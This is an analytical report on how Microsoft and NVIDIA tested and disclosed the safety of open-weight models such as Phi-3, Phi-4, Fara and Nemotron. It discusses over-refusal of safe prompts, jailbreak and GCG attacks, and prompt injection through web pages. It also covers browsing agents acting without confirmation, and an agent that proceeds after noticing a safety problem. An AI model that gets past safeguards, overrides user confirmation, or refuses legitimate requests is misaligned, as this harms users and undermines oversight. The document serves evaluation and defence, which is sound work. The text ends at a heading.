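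Phi-3-mini refused 75.0% of the unsafe prompts and 23.2% of the safe ones. In whole prompts, it failed to refuse 0.25 × 200 = 50 unsafe requests, and it refused 0.232 × 250 = 58 safe ones. The same arithmetic for the other models gives:

| Model | Unsafe prompts not refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 42 | 31 |
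| Phi-2 | 197 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 192 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 9 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 6 |

Microsoft describes these results as a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Phi-3-small shows this trade-off, since it refused nearly all the unsafe requests but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. The trade-off doesn't explain Phi-3-mini's result, because Llama 3 did better on both counts. The paper states that Llama 3 slightly outperformed Phi-3-medium but doesn't mention the larger gap with Phi-3-mini, the model Microsoft promoted for phones.

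The exact counts depend on how refusals are identified. Röttger and colleagues read every answer themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects and then helps anyway. They also tried a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". For one version of Mistral 7B with added safety instructions, the human readers found a full or partial refusal on 96.5% of unsafe prompts, while the program detected refusals on only 67%. The Phi-3 paper gives a single refusal rate for each set and doesn't explain who or what graded the answers or how partial refusals were counted.

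An answer to an unsafe prompt also isn't necessarily harmful, since it may be wrong or useless. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer a prompt as compliance, however inaccurate it is. They warn that their unsafe prompts mainly serve as a check on the safe ones and aren't a comprehensive safety test. All the prompts are single English sentences, so XSTest doesn't cover the disguised requests and long conversations that the red team used. It therefore helps show how Phi-3-mini would treat an ordinary user's awkwardly worded question, but is little help in judging how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

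### Recognising harmful text

Two further public benchmarks mostly measure whether a model recognises harm. DecodingTrust covers stereotypes, privacy, fairness and several kinds of robustness, meaning how consistently a model recognises a problem when someone rewords it. ToxiGen tests how well a model detects hateful text, including text without obvious slurs. The table gives each score out of 100, and higher is always better.

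| | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype bias | 98.3 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | 49.0 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 64.3 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 64.4 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 66.6 | 63.5 | 71.9 | 46.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Privacy | 92.6 | 99.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 68.8 | 90.5 |
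| Machine ethics | 75.4 | 77.5 | 73.7 | 42.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 82.5 | 58.9 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 82.7 | 95.0 |
| ToxiGen | 76.4 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 67.7 | 57.2 |

Microsoft acknowledges that no model was best overall on DecodingTrust. Phi-3-small had the highest privacy score and the lowest fairness score. The fairness score measures whether a model's answers stay the same when only an attribute such as a person's gender changes. On ToxiGen, all three Phi-3 models beat the others. Neither comparison includes Llama 3, the strongest competing model on XSTest, and Microsoft gives no reason for leaving it out.

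According to the paper, readers should treat the DecodingTrust scores as measures of language skill more than of what the model writes. The same applies to ToxiGen. A model that reliably recognises hate speech could make a good content filter but may still write hate speech on request.

### The 75% fall in harmful responses

For its headline result, Microsoft ran prompts from the red team on Phi-3 with and without safety training. Averaged over the harm categories, the safety-trained version produced 75% less harmful content. This is good evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour, but it isn't an estimate of how much less harm people would encounter in use.

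The main reason is the choice of prompts. Microsoft notes that the percentages are inflated, because the red team wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers. Most users never write such prompts, and the training may have helped them less. In an example with invented numbers, safety training cuts harmful answers to deliberate attacks by 75% but cuts accidental ones by only 20%:

| | Conversations | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fall |
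|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 75% |
| Ordinary use | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,001,000 | 1,600 | 950 | 41% |

Harmful answers would fall by 41% overall, and most of those remaining would go to people who hadn't asked for them. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this probably worse than giving the same content to someone who worked to get it.

The test prompts may also have been too close to the training data. Microsoft wrote training examples to fix the faults the red team reported, then measured the improvement on prompts the red team had used. The paper doesn't say whether Microsoft set aside some of those prompts only for testing. If it didn't, the model may have learned to refuse those particular attacks and would do less well against new ones.

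Mistakes by the judge can move the figure in either direction. In the simplest case that Chouldechova and colleagues analyse, the measured rate of harmful answers is

T × a + F × (1 − a),

where a is the true rate, T is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and F is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose T is 0.9, F is 0.1, and training cuts the true rate from 40% to 5%. The measured rate falls from 42% to 14%. That looks like a fall of 67%, although the real one is 87.5%. So the 75% may even understate the improvement on these prompts.

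How much safety training appears to help also depends on the test. A later version of the *Phi-3 Technical Report* compares Phi-3.5-Vision, which accepts images, with and without safety training on three benchmarks scored from 0 to 10. The training raised the score from 4.66 to 9.10 on the public benchmark VLGuard, but only from 7.06 to 8.16 on Microsoft's internal benchmark. That report also lists specific remaining faults, which the main Phi-3 paper rarely does. The vision model sometimes solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and sometimes described scam images containing disinformation.

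In a July 2024 blog post promoting the Phi-3 result, Microsoft wrote that the method had "significantly reduced harmful content by 75%". The post doesn't mention that the figure came from the red team's prompts, so a reader could easily assume it applies to everyday use.

### Other languages and longer conversations

For Phi-3.5, Microsoft's red team extended its tests beyond English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Safety post-training had used only English, yet they found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well". They give no figures, and they say languages with less training data need further study.

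The benchmark scores are a little less reassuring. When GPT-4 prompted it for harmful content over several turns, Phi-3.5-mini had a defect rate of 0.6% in English, 1.5% in Chinese and 1.6% in Spanish. These rates are low, and lower than those of Mistral-Nemo, a larger model. On XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% of the prompts in German but only 60.0% in Japanese, compared with 67.3% in Japanese for Mistral-Nemo.

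Microsoft's model card for *Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct* also reports that the red team found the models may be more vulnerable to longer jailbreaks spread over many turns, in English and in other languages. The card doesn't give the length of the conversations, how often the attacks worked or what harmful content they produced. A company building a chatbot therefore can't tell from the card whether to cut conversations off after five turns or fifty. Both Phi-3.5 text models had clearly lower defect rates than Mistral-Nemo on the internal jailbreak benchmark, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed this weakness.

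According to the card, the red team concentrated on the MoE model, the largest and most capable of the three Phi-3.5 models. That makes sense if the main concern is what a model can do at its best, but less sense for faults that matter most when many people use a model, because the mini version is cheaper to run and fits on more devices. Microsoft's card in Azure's catalogue, *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)*, warns about bias, misinformation and other limitations, but it contains no safety scores and doesn't mention the jailbreak finding. Its only warning about long conversations is that answers may become repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent.

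### Tests missing from the paper

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports no test of whether the models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible reason, arguing that a small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of such weapons and so "may not need to be assessed" for this risk. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives this some support. Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 85.8 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Microsoft writes that the model can't store many facts. However, Microsoft also suggests compensating for this by connecting the model to a search engine, and an early version of Phi-3-medium beat GPT-3.5 by 69.4 to 63.4 on a benchmark of medical exam questions. These benchmarks don't measure dangerous knowledge, and the evidence as a whole is a poor reason to skip an inexpensive test that would.

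The testing also included no attacker above the intermediate level. In the most technical attacks, attackers use the model's weights to calculate a string of text that will defeat its safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend giving priority to simpler attacks, because real attackers prefer them and because technical attacks need a lot of computing power and full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. But anyone who downloads Phi-3 has full access, and calculations on a 3.8-billion-parameter model take comparatively little computing power. The point about attackers' preferences still holds, since someone who can get the same answer with a jailbreak from a forum doesn't need a harder method.

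The paper reports no tests of tampering either, although it recommends further fine-tuning to fit the models to particular uses. In the July blog post, Microsoft also announced a service for fine-tuning Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium on Azure. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so customers needed to know how it affects Phi-3. Microsoft could have tested this by fine-tuning Phi-3 on an ordinary task, such as customer service, and repeating XSTest.

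Finally, the paper gives no score that would have stopped the release. Microsoft used the evaluations to choose the best candidate, which doesn't establish that the candidate was good enough to release. Microsoft may have set such a limit internally. *Introducing Phi-3* (2024), Microsoft's release announcement of 23 April, mentions a "sensitive use review" alongside red teaming and safety evaluation, but doesn't explain what the review could have blocked.

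### How much of the account outsiders can check

Readers can't verify most of the process, including the separation of the teams, the number of attacks and the manual checks on scores. They also can't reproduce the 75% figure, because Microsoft published neither the red team's prompts nor a copy of Phi-3 from before its safety training.

Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun XSTest, DecodingTrust and ToxiGen on the finished models, because both the tests and the models are public. This would make it risky for Microsoft to publish false scores. Microsoft also published unfavorable results, such as Phi-3-mini scoring worse than Llama 3 on both halves of XSTest. These results make the rest of the account more believable, because a company that tested only for show would seem to have little reason to include them.

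Even a completely honest account of safety testing is better evidence of faults than of safety, because a successful attack shows that a weakness exists, while a failed attack shows only that this attempt didn't work. Röttger and colleagues likewise say that failing XSTest reveals a specific weakness but doing well on it doesn't establish a general strength. Microsoft's account is good evidence of serious work that improved how the models handle offensive and harmful content in chat, but it provides no evidence about weapons knowledge or tampering.

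The timing of publication also limited its use. In April 2024, people who downloaded Phi-3-mini could read a short safety section in the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, with the internal benchmark scores and a chart of harmful responses before and after training. Microsoft did not publish the description of the two attackers, the XSTest results or the over-refusal figures until July, about three months after it released the weights. According to the release announcement, Microsoft had done its testing before the release, so only publication was delayed.

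In its blog post, Microsoft says it retrained Phi-3-mini in June to follow instructions better. The post lists gains in reasoning and formatting but gives no new safety scores. Apart from rounding, the internal benchmark scores for Phi-3-mini in the July paper are the same as those from April, so they appear to describe the April weights. A developer who downloaded the updated model that summer couldn't tell whether it would score the same.

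## Microsoft's safety reporting after Phi-3

For the open-weight models that followed Phi-3, Microsoft put its safety results in a section of each technical report. These sections became more detailed at first, and the fullest, from March 2025, covered Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal, a related model that accepts speech and images. Later sections had less detail, and a year later the one for a reasoning model that reads images contained only two scores. With its Fara models, which operate a web browser for the user, Microsoft introduced tests of what a model does as well as what it writes, but those tests are small.

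| Model and date | Red teaming described | Safety scores published | Weaknesses disclosed | Change in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, December 2024 | AI Red Team, two weeks | Five internal benchmark scores | Invented facts; some remaining bias and inappropriate content | Mostly carried forward, with one new attack |
| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal, March 2025 | Independent Microsoft team, length not given | Harmful content, jailbreaks, over-refusal, eight languages, speech, images | Persuasion and manipulation of context | Grew |
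| Fara-7B, November 2025 | Automated | Refusals, 23 tests of stopping in time, 13 adversarial tasks | Acted without confirmation; may obey malicious web pages | New kinds of test |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, March 2026 | Automated | Two defect rates | No specific safety weakness | Shrank |
| Fara1.5, May 2026 | Automated, plus an internal set of attacks | One refusal score | May obey malicious web pages | Old tests repeated, fewer figures |

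None of these safety sections reports testing whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Microsoft may have run such tests without publishing the results.

Microsoft's Phi-3, Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini reports all describe evaluations "across dozens of RAI harm categories", where RAI stands for responsible AI. For harmful text, the Phi-4-mini report gives scores in four categories: violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate.

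### Phi-4 and its old comparisons

Microsoft tested Phi-4 on the internal benchmark it had used for Phi-3, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Phi-4 mostly did better than Phi-3-medium, which has the same number of parameters. The defect rate for third-party protected material fell from 25.1% to 12.1%, and the rate for jailbreaks from 11.1% to 7.3%. But when Microsoft tested whether the models would continue a harmful text, the rate of severe answers rose from 1.0% to 3.6%, the highest of any model in the comparison. Microsoft doesn't discuss this result in the report's safety section.

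The comparison has two problems. First, Microsoft appears to have reused the scores for the Google, Meta and Mistral models, which match those in the Phi-3 report. GPT-4 simulated the user and graded the answers in the Phi-3 tests, but the newer GPT-4o did both for Phi-4, so some of the difference in scores may come from the change of grader. Second, Microsoft chose weak models for comparison. It called Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B the closest model to Phi-4 and compared their general abilities, but the safety table compares Phi-4 only with older models, and those from other companies are about half its size.

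Microsoft's AI Red Team spent two weeks attacking Phi-4, imitating both average and adversarial users. The team found that it behaved similarly to Phi-3 and identified several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more safety training. The Phi-4 report doesn't name those behaviours or give the number of successful attacks.

The red team also tried GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's weights to calculate harmful strings of text. The Phi-3 paper didn't include this kind of attack. The strings the team calculated on Phi-3-medium didn't work on Phi-4. This is useful evidence about strings copied from another model, but anyone who downloads Phi-4 can run GCG on it directly, and the report includes no test of that.

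The red team and a member of Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board helped to evaluate the model, according to the report's acknowledgements. So people outside the model's team took part, but it is unclear from the report whether the board could have stopped the release.

### More tests for Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal

Microsoft's refusal training for Phi-3.5 was in English only. For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft machine-translated its safety data into the other main languages the model supports, then tested for harmful content in eight languages. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives an average defect rate of 3.91%, down from 6.31% for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-4-mini's rate was highest in Chinese, at 6.25%.

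Microsoft also repeated its English test with well-known jailbreaks added to the prompts. The table gives the average share of harmful answers in each version.

| Model | Without jailbreaks | With known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 4% | 2.25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.25% | 5.25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.25% | 14% |

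Adding a jailbreak made the two Phi-4 models' responses safer. Microsoft says this is because the models seem to detect the jailbreak and become more cautious. If so, the low rates apply to attacks that resemble known ones, and a new attack might not trigger the same caution. Consistent with this, the red team found Phi-4-multimodal more likely to give undesirable answers when testers manipulated the context or used persuasion, and persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian. Microsoft doesn't report how often either technique succeeded.

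Phi-4-mini also did better than Phi-3-mini on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark. It failed to refuse 13 of the 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 50 for Phi-3-mini, but it still refused 52 of the 250 safe ones. Phi-4-multimodal refused 66 of the safe prompts.

For speech, Microsoft converted its written safety data into spoken prompts. It acknowledged that the data contained no sounds other than voices and that the training included no jailbreaks designed for audio. Spoken prompts produced harmful answers 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, a much larger model.

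Microsoft also designed a test for whether the model guesses private facts about people from their voices, a harm specific to speech. Phi-4-multimodal guessed attributes such as personality or country of origin on 27% of the prompts. Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction from the application's developer) cut this to 0.4%. But the 27% figure is more relevant to people who download the model, because they can leave the instruction out.

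Phi-4-multimodal scored higher than Phi-3.5-Vision on one image safety benchmark and slightly lower on two others. Still, it was the only release for which Microsoft clearly expanded its tests to cover each new type of input.

### Two scores for a reasoning model that reads images

Microsoft launched three reasoning models in April 2025, and the strongest rivalled OpenAI's o3-mini on at least one benchmark, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft's most capable new Phi 4 AI model*. Microsoft's catalogue page *Phi-4-Reasoning* goes further, claiming that the 14-billion-parameter model approaches the full DeepSeek R1 in performance. These claims weaken the red team's earlier suggestion that small models may not need tests for weapons knowledge because they know so little. Even the original Phi-4 had outscored GPT-4o, which helped train it, on graduate-level science questions. Such scores make a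 cheap test for dangerous knowledge easier to justify, though they don't demonstrate that the models have it.

In March 2026 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which combines Phi-4-reasoning with a model that converts images into numbers, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) explains. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) says the safety evaluation built on the one for Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft used automated red teaming on its Azure cloud platform and reported defect rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images.

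The image rate is about three times the text rate, and Microsoft doesn't explain why in the safety section. The section also has no scores for comparable models and no separate results for jailbreaks, invented information or copyright, although Microsoft says it tested all three. Readers can't tell whether the 4.5% is mainly mild insults or instructions for violence.

The model can reason at length before answering or answer directly, and users can force either mode. The published rates don't distinguish between the two modes, so readers can't tell from them whether reasoning makes the model safer. Microsoft also released code for fine-tuning the model, but the safety section reports no test of how fine-tuning affects the model's refusals.

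### Fara-7B and harm through actions

Fara-7B, released in November 2025, receives a screenshot of a web page, writes a short line of reasoning and chooses an action, such as clicking a particular point. Software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. Microsoft built the model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, so it doesn't inherit Phi's safety training.

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, divide the risks into three kinds and test each one separately.

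| Risk | Example | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The user asks it to buy illegal drugs | 111 harmful tasks written by Microsoft | Refused 81.9% |
| Mistake on a harmless task | It emails the wrong person | 23 tasks on copies of popular websites | Stopped in time on 19 |
| Harmful website | An email tricks it into clicking a bad link | 13 adversarial tasks | Avoided harm on 9 |

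The largest of the three tests covers the risk most similar to a chatbot's. Fara-7B also refused 94.2% of tasks on AgentHarm-Chat, a public benchmark. Both results were better than those of OpenAI's computer-use model, though Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that training on similar data may have helped Fara-7B on Microsoft's own tasks. A refusal test can't detect the other two risks, because they arise when the user's request is harmless.

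Microsoft's main protection against mistakes is to make Fara-7B stop at "critical points", which are steps that use personal information, send a message on the user's behalf or are hard to reverse. In two of the four failures, the model only marked an email as read. In the third it liked a post, as the user had asked, and in the fourth it published a post without confirmation.

With only 23 tasks, the result is consistent with a true stopping rate anywhere from about 63% to 93%. Even if we count only the published post as a serious failure, one in 23 matters for a model that someone uses every day. At that rate, a user whose tasks reached 20 critical points would have about a 59% chance of at least one such failure. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure. Awadallah and colleagues recognise this limitation and call for more comprehensive testing.

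All four failures on the adversarial tasks involved links to local or saved files, and the browser's sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, blocked them. Someone who runs the downloaded weights without a sandbox would not have this protection. Microsoft recommends a sandbox, constant human supervision and limits on which sites the model can visit, and it advises against commercial use without further testing.

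Microsoft used only about 3,000 refusal examples in a training set of 1.8 million. When it used more, the model began to refuse harmless requests, such as one for the best sushi restaurant in New York. However, the safety tests do not measure over-refusal.

Microsoft had an outside company, Browserbase, check Fara-7B's task success with human graders. The graders found that it completed 62% of tasks on one browsing benchmark, compared with 73.5% according to the automated grader. The safety section describes no similar outside check, although one could have been equally informative.

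### The red team's priorities

Bullwinkel and colleagues set out the AI Red Team's approach ten months before Fara-7B came out. They argue that red teaming should go beyond model safety benchmarks and imitate real attacks on complete systems. They also accept that there are good reasons to doubt how well current red teaming works. For Fara, the complete system includes the browser, the user's accounts and the pages the model visits, so an attacker could target any of them.

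Fara-7B can spend money and send messages, which calls for more testing if limited abilities are a reason for less. The model card, Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025), describes automated red teaming for groundedness, jailbreaks, harmful content and copyright violations, all of which apply equally to a chatbot. The safety section doesn't mention Microsoft's AI Red Team, though the team may have tested the model anyway.

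Other research suggests that this gap matters. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes computer-use agents that focus on how to take the next step and largely ignore whether they should. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 identified a safety problem with creating a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, then went ahead because the user had asked for it. An agent that refuses openly harmful requests can therefore still cause harm during an ordinary task.

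### Fara1.5 and permission to finish the job

Microsoft trained Fara-7B never to pass a critical point. The three Fara1.5 models, released in May 2026, can pay, submit a form or send a message once the user has given permission. In its announcement, Microsoft says it "recalibrated" the critical points to avoid blocking routine work. The change is reasonable, since an assistant that can't finish a booking is of limited use, but the model could now submit the wrong dates after the user has approved a booking, or treat permission for one purchase as permission for another.

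In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address permission in training by sorting tasks into eight types, based on whether the user has authorised the action, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal information. An automated check then rejects any training example that continues past a critical point without approval.

The published tests changed less. Awadallah and colleagues repeated the earlier critical-point test and reported that the models stopped about as often as Fara-7B did, but they gave no rate in the safety section. The test also measures only whether a model stops, not whether it does the right thing once it has permission.

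All three models refused all 111 of Microsoft's harmful tasks, compared with 81.9% for Fara-7B. But Microsoft had trained them on reworded versions of those tasks, so the perfect score isn't good evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar requests. Microsoft also tested prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant to take over the model. The safety section describes the models as robust to it but gives no figure, while Microsoft's *Fara1.5-4B* model card lists it as a known risk. The card contains no safety scores, and the automated red teaming it describes covers the same four areas as that in the Fara-7B card.

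Microsoft already has a good way to measure harmful actions. For Fara1.5, it built working copies of email, calendar and other services, whose databases it can compare before and after a task. The 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 71.8% of new tasks in these environments. The main results don't separate the other 28.2% into tasks the model left unfinished and tasks in which it changed something it shouldn't have. That breakdown would be more informative about safety than another refusal score.

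Even the models' abilities are hard to establish from Microsoft's documents. The announcement gives the largest Fara1.5 model a score of more than 90% on the Online-Mind2Web browsing benchmark, but the technical report gives 72.3%. The two figures may come from different test procedures.

Microsoft released the weights of Aion Instruct before the technical report, so many people may use the model in Edge before outsiders can read about any safety tests in that report.

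## NVIDIA's tests and model cards for Nemotron

NVIDIA's safety reporting, like Microsoft's, has become less informative about results. In June 2024 NVIDIA listed several failures of Nemotron-4 340B, including poor resistance to jailbreaks. Its 2026 reports on Nemotron 3 and 3.5 describe how NVIDIA prepared safety training data, but the main results table for Nemotron 3.5 Super contains no safety benchmark. Since October 2026 the company has published guidance and tools that help companies test and retrain open-weight models themselves.

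### Nemotron-4 340B and its admitted weaknesses

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA tested the model for harmful content with the AEGIS benchmark and for security weaknesses with the garak scanner, and also used human red teamers. The report has no separate results for the human red teaming.

AEGIS includes a set of prompts and conversations labelled by people, and guard models that classify answers as safe or unsafe. It covers 12 critical risks, such as violence and criminal planning, and adds a "Needs Caution" category for cases without enough context to judge. NVIDIA gave the test prompts to Nemotron-4 and to Meta's Llama 3 70B, and an AEGIS guard model graded the answers. The two models produced similar shares of unsafe answers. Some of Nemotron's unsafe answers concerned criminal planning or controlled drugs, and NVIDIA said it planned to fix these in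 later updates.

NVIDIA made the model, the test and the grader. It acknowledged that the grader could mistake safe responses for unsafe ones and unsafe responses for safe ones, and that it had not yet measured the grader's error rate against human labels. The comparison is therefore rough evidence that Nemotron-4 was about as safe as Llama on ordinary harmful requests.

Garak works like the scanners that security staff run on computer networks. It sends the model prompts based on known kinds of attack, checks the replies automatically and reports where the model failed. NVIDIA scanned Nemotron-4 at several stages of development, in ten categories that included jailbreaks, prompt injection and the repetition of training data. It summed up the results as "nominal to good performance", then listed three weaknesses from its testing:

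| Weakness | Finding | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | The model refused some requests but answered others, including some as direct as "Write me a virus" | Whether the code worked |
| False answers to leading questions | It gave yes-or-no answers to impossible logic problems and denied that some prime numbers were prime | The success rate, which NVIDIA called "low" |
| Jailbreaks | It passed fewer than 30% of attempted jailbreaks | The exact rate and the number of attempts |

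The jailbreak result is hard to reconcile with "nominal to good". If more than 70% of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has more than a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. NVIDIA released the model despite this result, but it deserves credit for publishing the figure, because a company planning a public chatbot could see that Nemotron-4 needed an external filter.

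The model's size limited the danger somewhat. At two bytes each, its 340 billion parameters take up 680 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Some newer Nemotron models are small enough to fit on one. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), for instance, describes a model that NVIDIA designed for local use.

### Safety data for Nemotron 3 and 3.5

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA prepared training examples with several kinds of refusal, and some of the safety answers point people to helplines. NVIDIA filtered the answers with a content-safety classifier. The variety is useful because a benchmark may count a flat refusal as safe even if it is a poor reply to someone in distress.

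NVIDIA developed this approach further for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), where it introduced an explicit policy for choosing the kind of response. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Sort the prompt into one of several classes, each with its own way of responding.
2. Produce reasoning that considers the safety guidelines.
3. Write an answer that follows the guidelines without unnecessary references to them.
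4. Run a content-moderation classifier and filter out any answer it flags.

For example, a model should directly answer someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and include a warning, but refuse to help someone gas a neighbour. A model that learns only from examples labelled "safe" and "unsafe" might treat both requests the same way because both involve toxic gas. The policy should therefore reduce over-refusal as well as harmful answers, although a description of the training data can't show whether it did.

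*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes largely the same safety data mixture as NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA added examples about demographic bias and about "dual-risk" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive content, which presumably means information with both legitimate and dangerous uses. NVIDIA therefore considered weapons during safety training, a subject missing from the safety sections of Microsoft's Phi reports. But this data only teaches the model how to respond to such requests and doesn't test what it knows.

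NVIDIA also publishes some of its safety data, which other developers can reuse. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes how its developers translated NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety v2 dataset, kept about two-thirds of it in Arabic and one-third in English, and removed the 3.4% of examples that failed translation checks. They built most of their other safety data around failures of earlier Jais models and topics that are sensitive in their region, such as religion and national leadership. Microsoft's red-team prompts for Phi-3 remain private, so other developers can't adapt them to local needs as the Jais developers did with NVIDIA's data.

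NVIDIA has specialist safety staff too. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) lists 21 people under "Safety" in its credits, including Leon Derczynski and Shaona Ghosh, who led the papers on garak and AEGIS. A lack of published scores therefore does not mean that nobody at NVIDIA worked on safety.

### Measured results and form answers

The main results table for Nemotron 3.5 Super has 39 rows, covering subjects such as coding, science, images and translation. None is for a safety benchmark like AEGIS or XSTest. NVIDIA may have run such tests without including them, but the table doesn't show how often Super gives harmful answers or refuses harmless requests.

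The result most relevant to people who use the model in good faith comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Super answered 26.2% of its questions correctly. Its "non-hallucination" rate was about 70%, which means that when it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one only about 30% of the time and otherwise mostly declined to answer. Wrong answers as a share of all questions were therefore

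(1 − 0.262) × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

By the same calculation, the figure was about 17% for the older Ultra and 53% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which answered more questions correctly but rarely declined the ones it couldn't answer. This is good evidence that Super is comparatively cautious about facts. It doesn't show how often Super gives dangerous advice, because the calculation counts a wrong date and a wrong drug dose equally.

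NVIDIA also set limits for the compressed version of Super, which stores most of its weights at lower precision. It had to keep at least 99% of the original model's score on the median benchmark, and its answers could be no more than 5% longer. The released version kept 99.62%, and its answers were 0.44% longer. NVIDIA compared several candidates before choosing one, so these limits could have ruled some out. NVIDIA could easily have added a similar limit on unsafe answers, which would have been useful because compression can change a model's behaviour in ways that an average score hides.

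Model cards include safety information beyond the results table, but much of it isn't measurement. NVIDIA's standard card has separate sections for bias, privacy, and safety and security, which consist largely of short answers to fixed questions. The bias questions cover steps to reduce unwanted bias. The privacy questions cover personal data and whether the developer knows where its datasets came from, and the safety questions cover life-critical uses and restrictions on use.

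Some of these answers are useful. If NVIDIA states that a model isn't meant for life-critical decisions, a hospital has a clear reason not to use it for them. But the answers describe what the developer intended or did, not how the model behaved. To compare two models before using one to assess loans, a bank would need a measured result, such as "the model changed its decision in 3 of 100 cases when we changed the applicant's name", rather than a statement like "we reviewed the data for bias".

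The model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as copied in Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B NVFP4*, lists release tests in knowledge and reasoning, instruction following, coding, agentic tasks, tool use and long documents, but not safety. It describes these tests precisely and states that the scores apply to the official compressed version, so a company could reproduce the coding score quite closely. Doing so wouldn't help the company predict how Lightning responds to a jailbreak.

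Google takes a different approach with its own open-weight models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Google's closed Gemini models. This describes the process and gives no results, but it at least commits Google to a standard that outsiders can ask about.

### The October guidance for companies

On 16 October 2026, Scovetta (2026) introduced a white paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The white paper, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, contains a shared list of risks, evaluations and controls. It sorts the risks a company takes on when it uses an open-weight model into categories of harm and links them to tests.

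Four of its risk areas show how broad the list is. The tests in this table are ones that Scale AI, a data and AI company, used on Nemotron:

| Risk area | Example | Behaviour the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse | A user disguises a request for help with an attack as a training exercise | Declines it, but answers a similar harmless request |
| AI profiling | A company asks which job candidates are probably foreign-born | Declines, but still ranks candidates by interview score |
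| Excessive token generation | An attacker hides an instruction in an email to make the model produce useless text and run up costs | Ignores the instruction |
| Overreliance | A user trusts an answer although an essential fact is missing | Points out the missing fact |

Only the first item on the list resembles the harmful-content tests in most Phi reports. In the second, the customer itself asks for the harmful behaviour, perhaps without realising it may be unlawful. In the fourth, nobody intends harm. The list therefore covers harms that depend on how people use a model, which a small model can cause as easily as a large one.

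On 1 December NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools based on its joint work with Microsoft. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, describes common definitions of risk, evaluation methods and post-training techniques for reducing particular risks. Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, content safety, checking a model's use of tools, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin. NVIDIA is also working with the company Goodfire on a monitor that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent. This could allow a more precise response than a refusal, such as alerting a human reviewer.

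The process that IT之家 describes gives most of the work to the company using the model:

1. Choose a model and assess its abilities and risks.
2. Use post-training or other protections to address the risks that matter for the intended use.
3. Test the model again to see whether the changes worked.
4. Deploy it, for example through NVIDIA's NIM software.

### What deploying companies can and can't test

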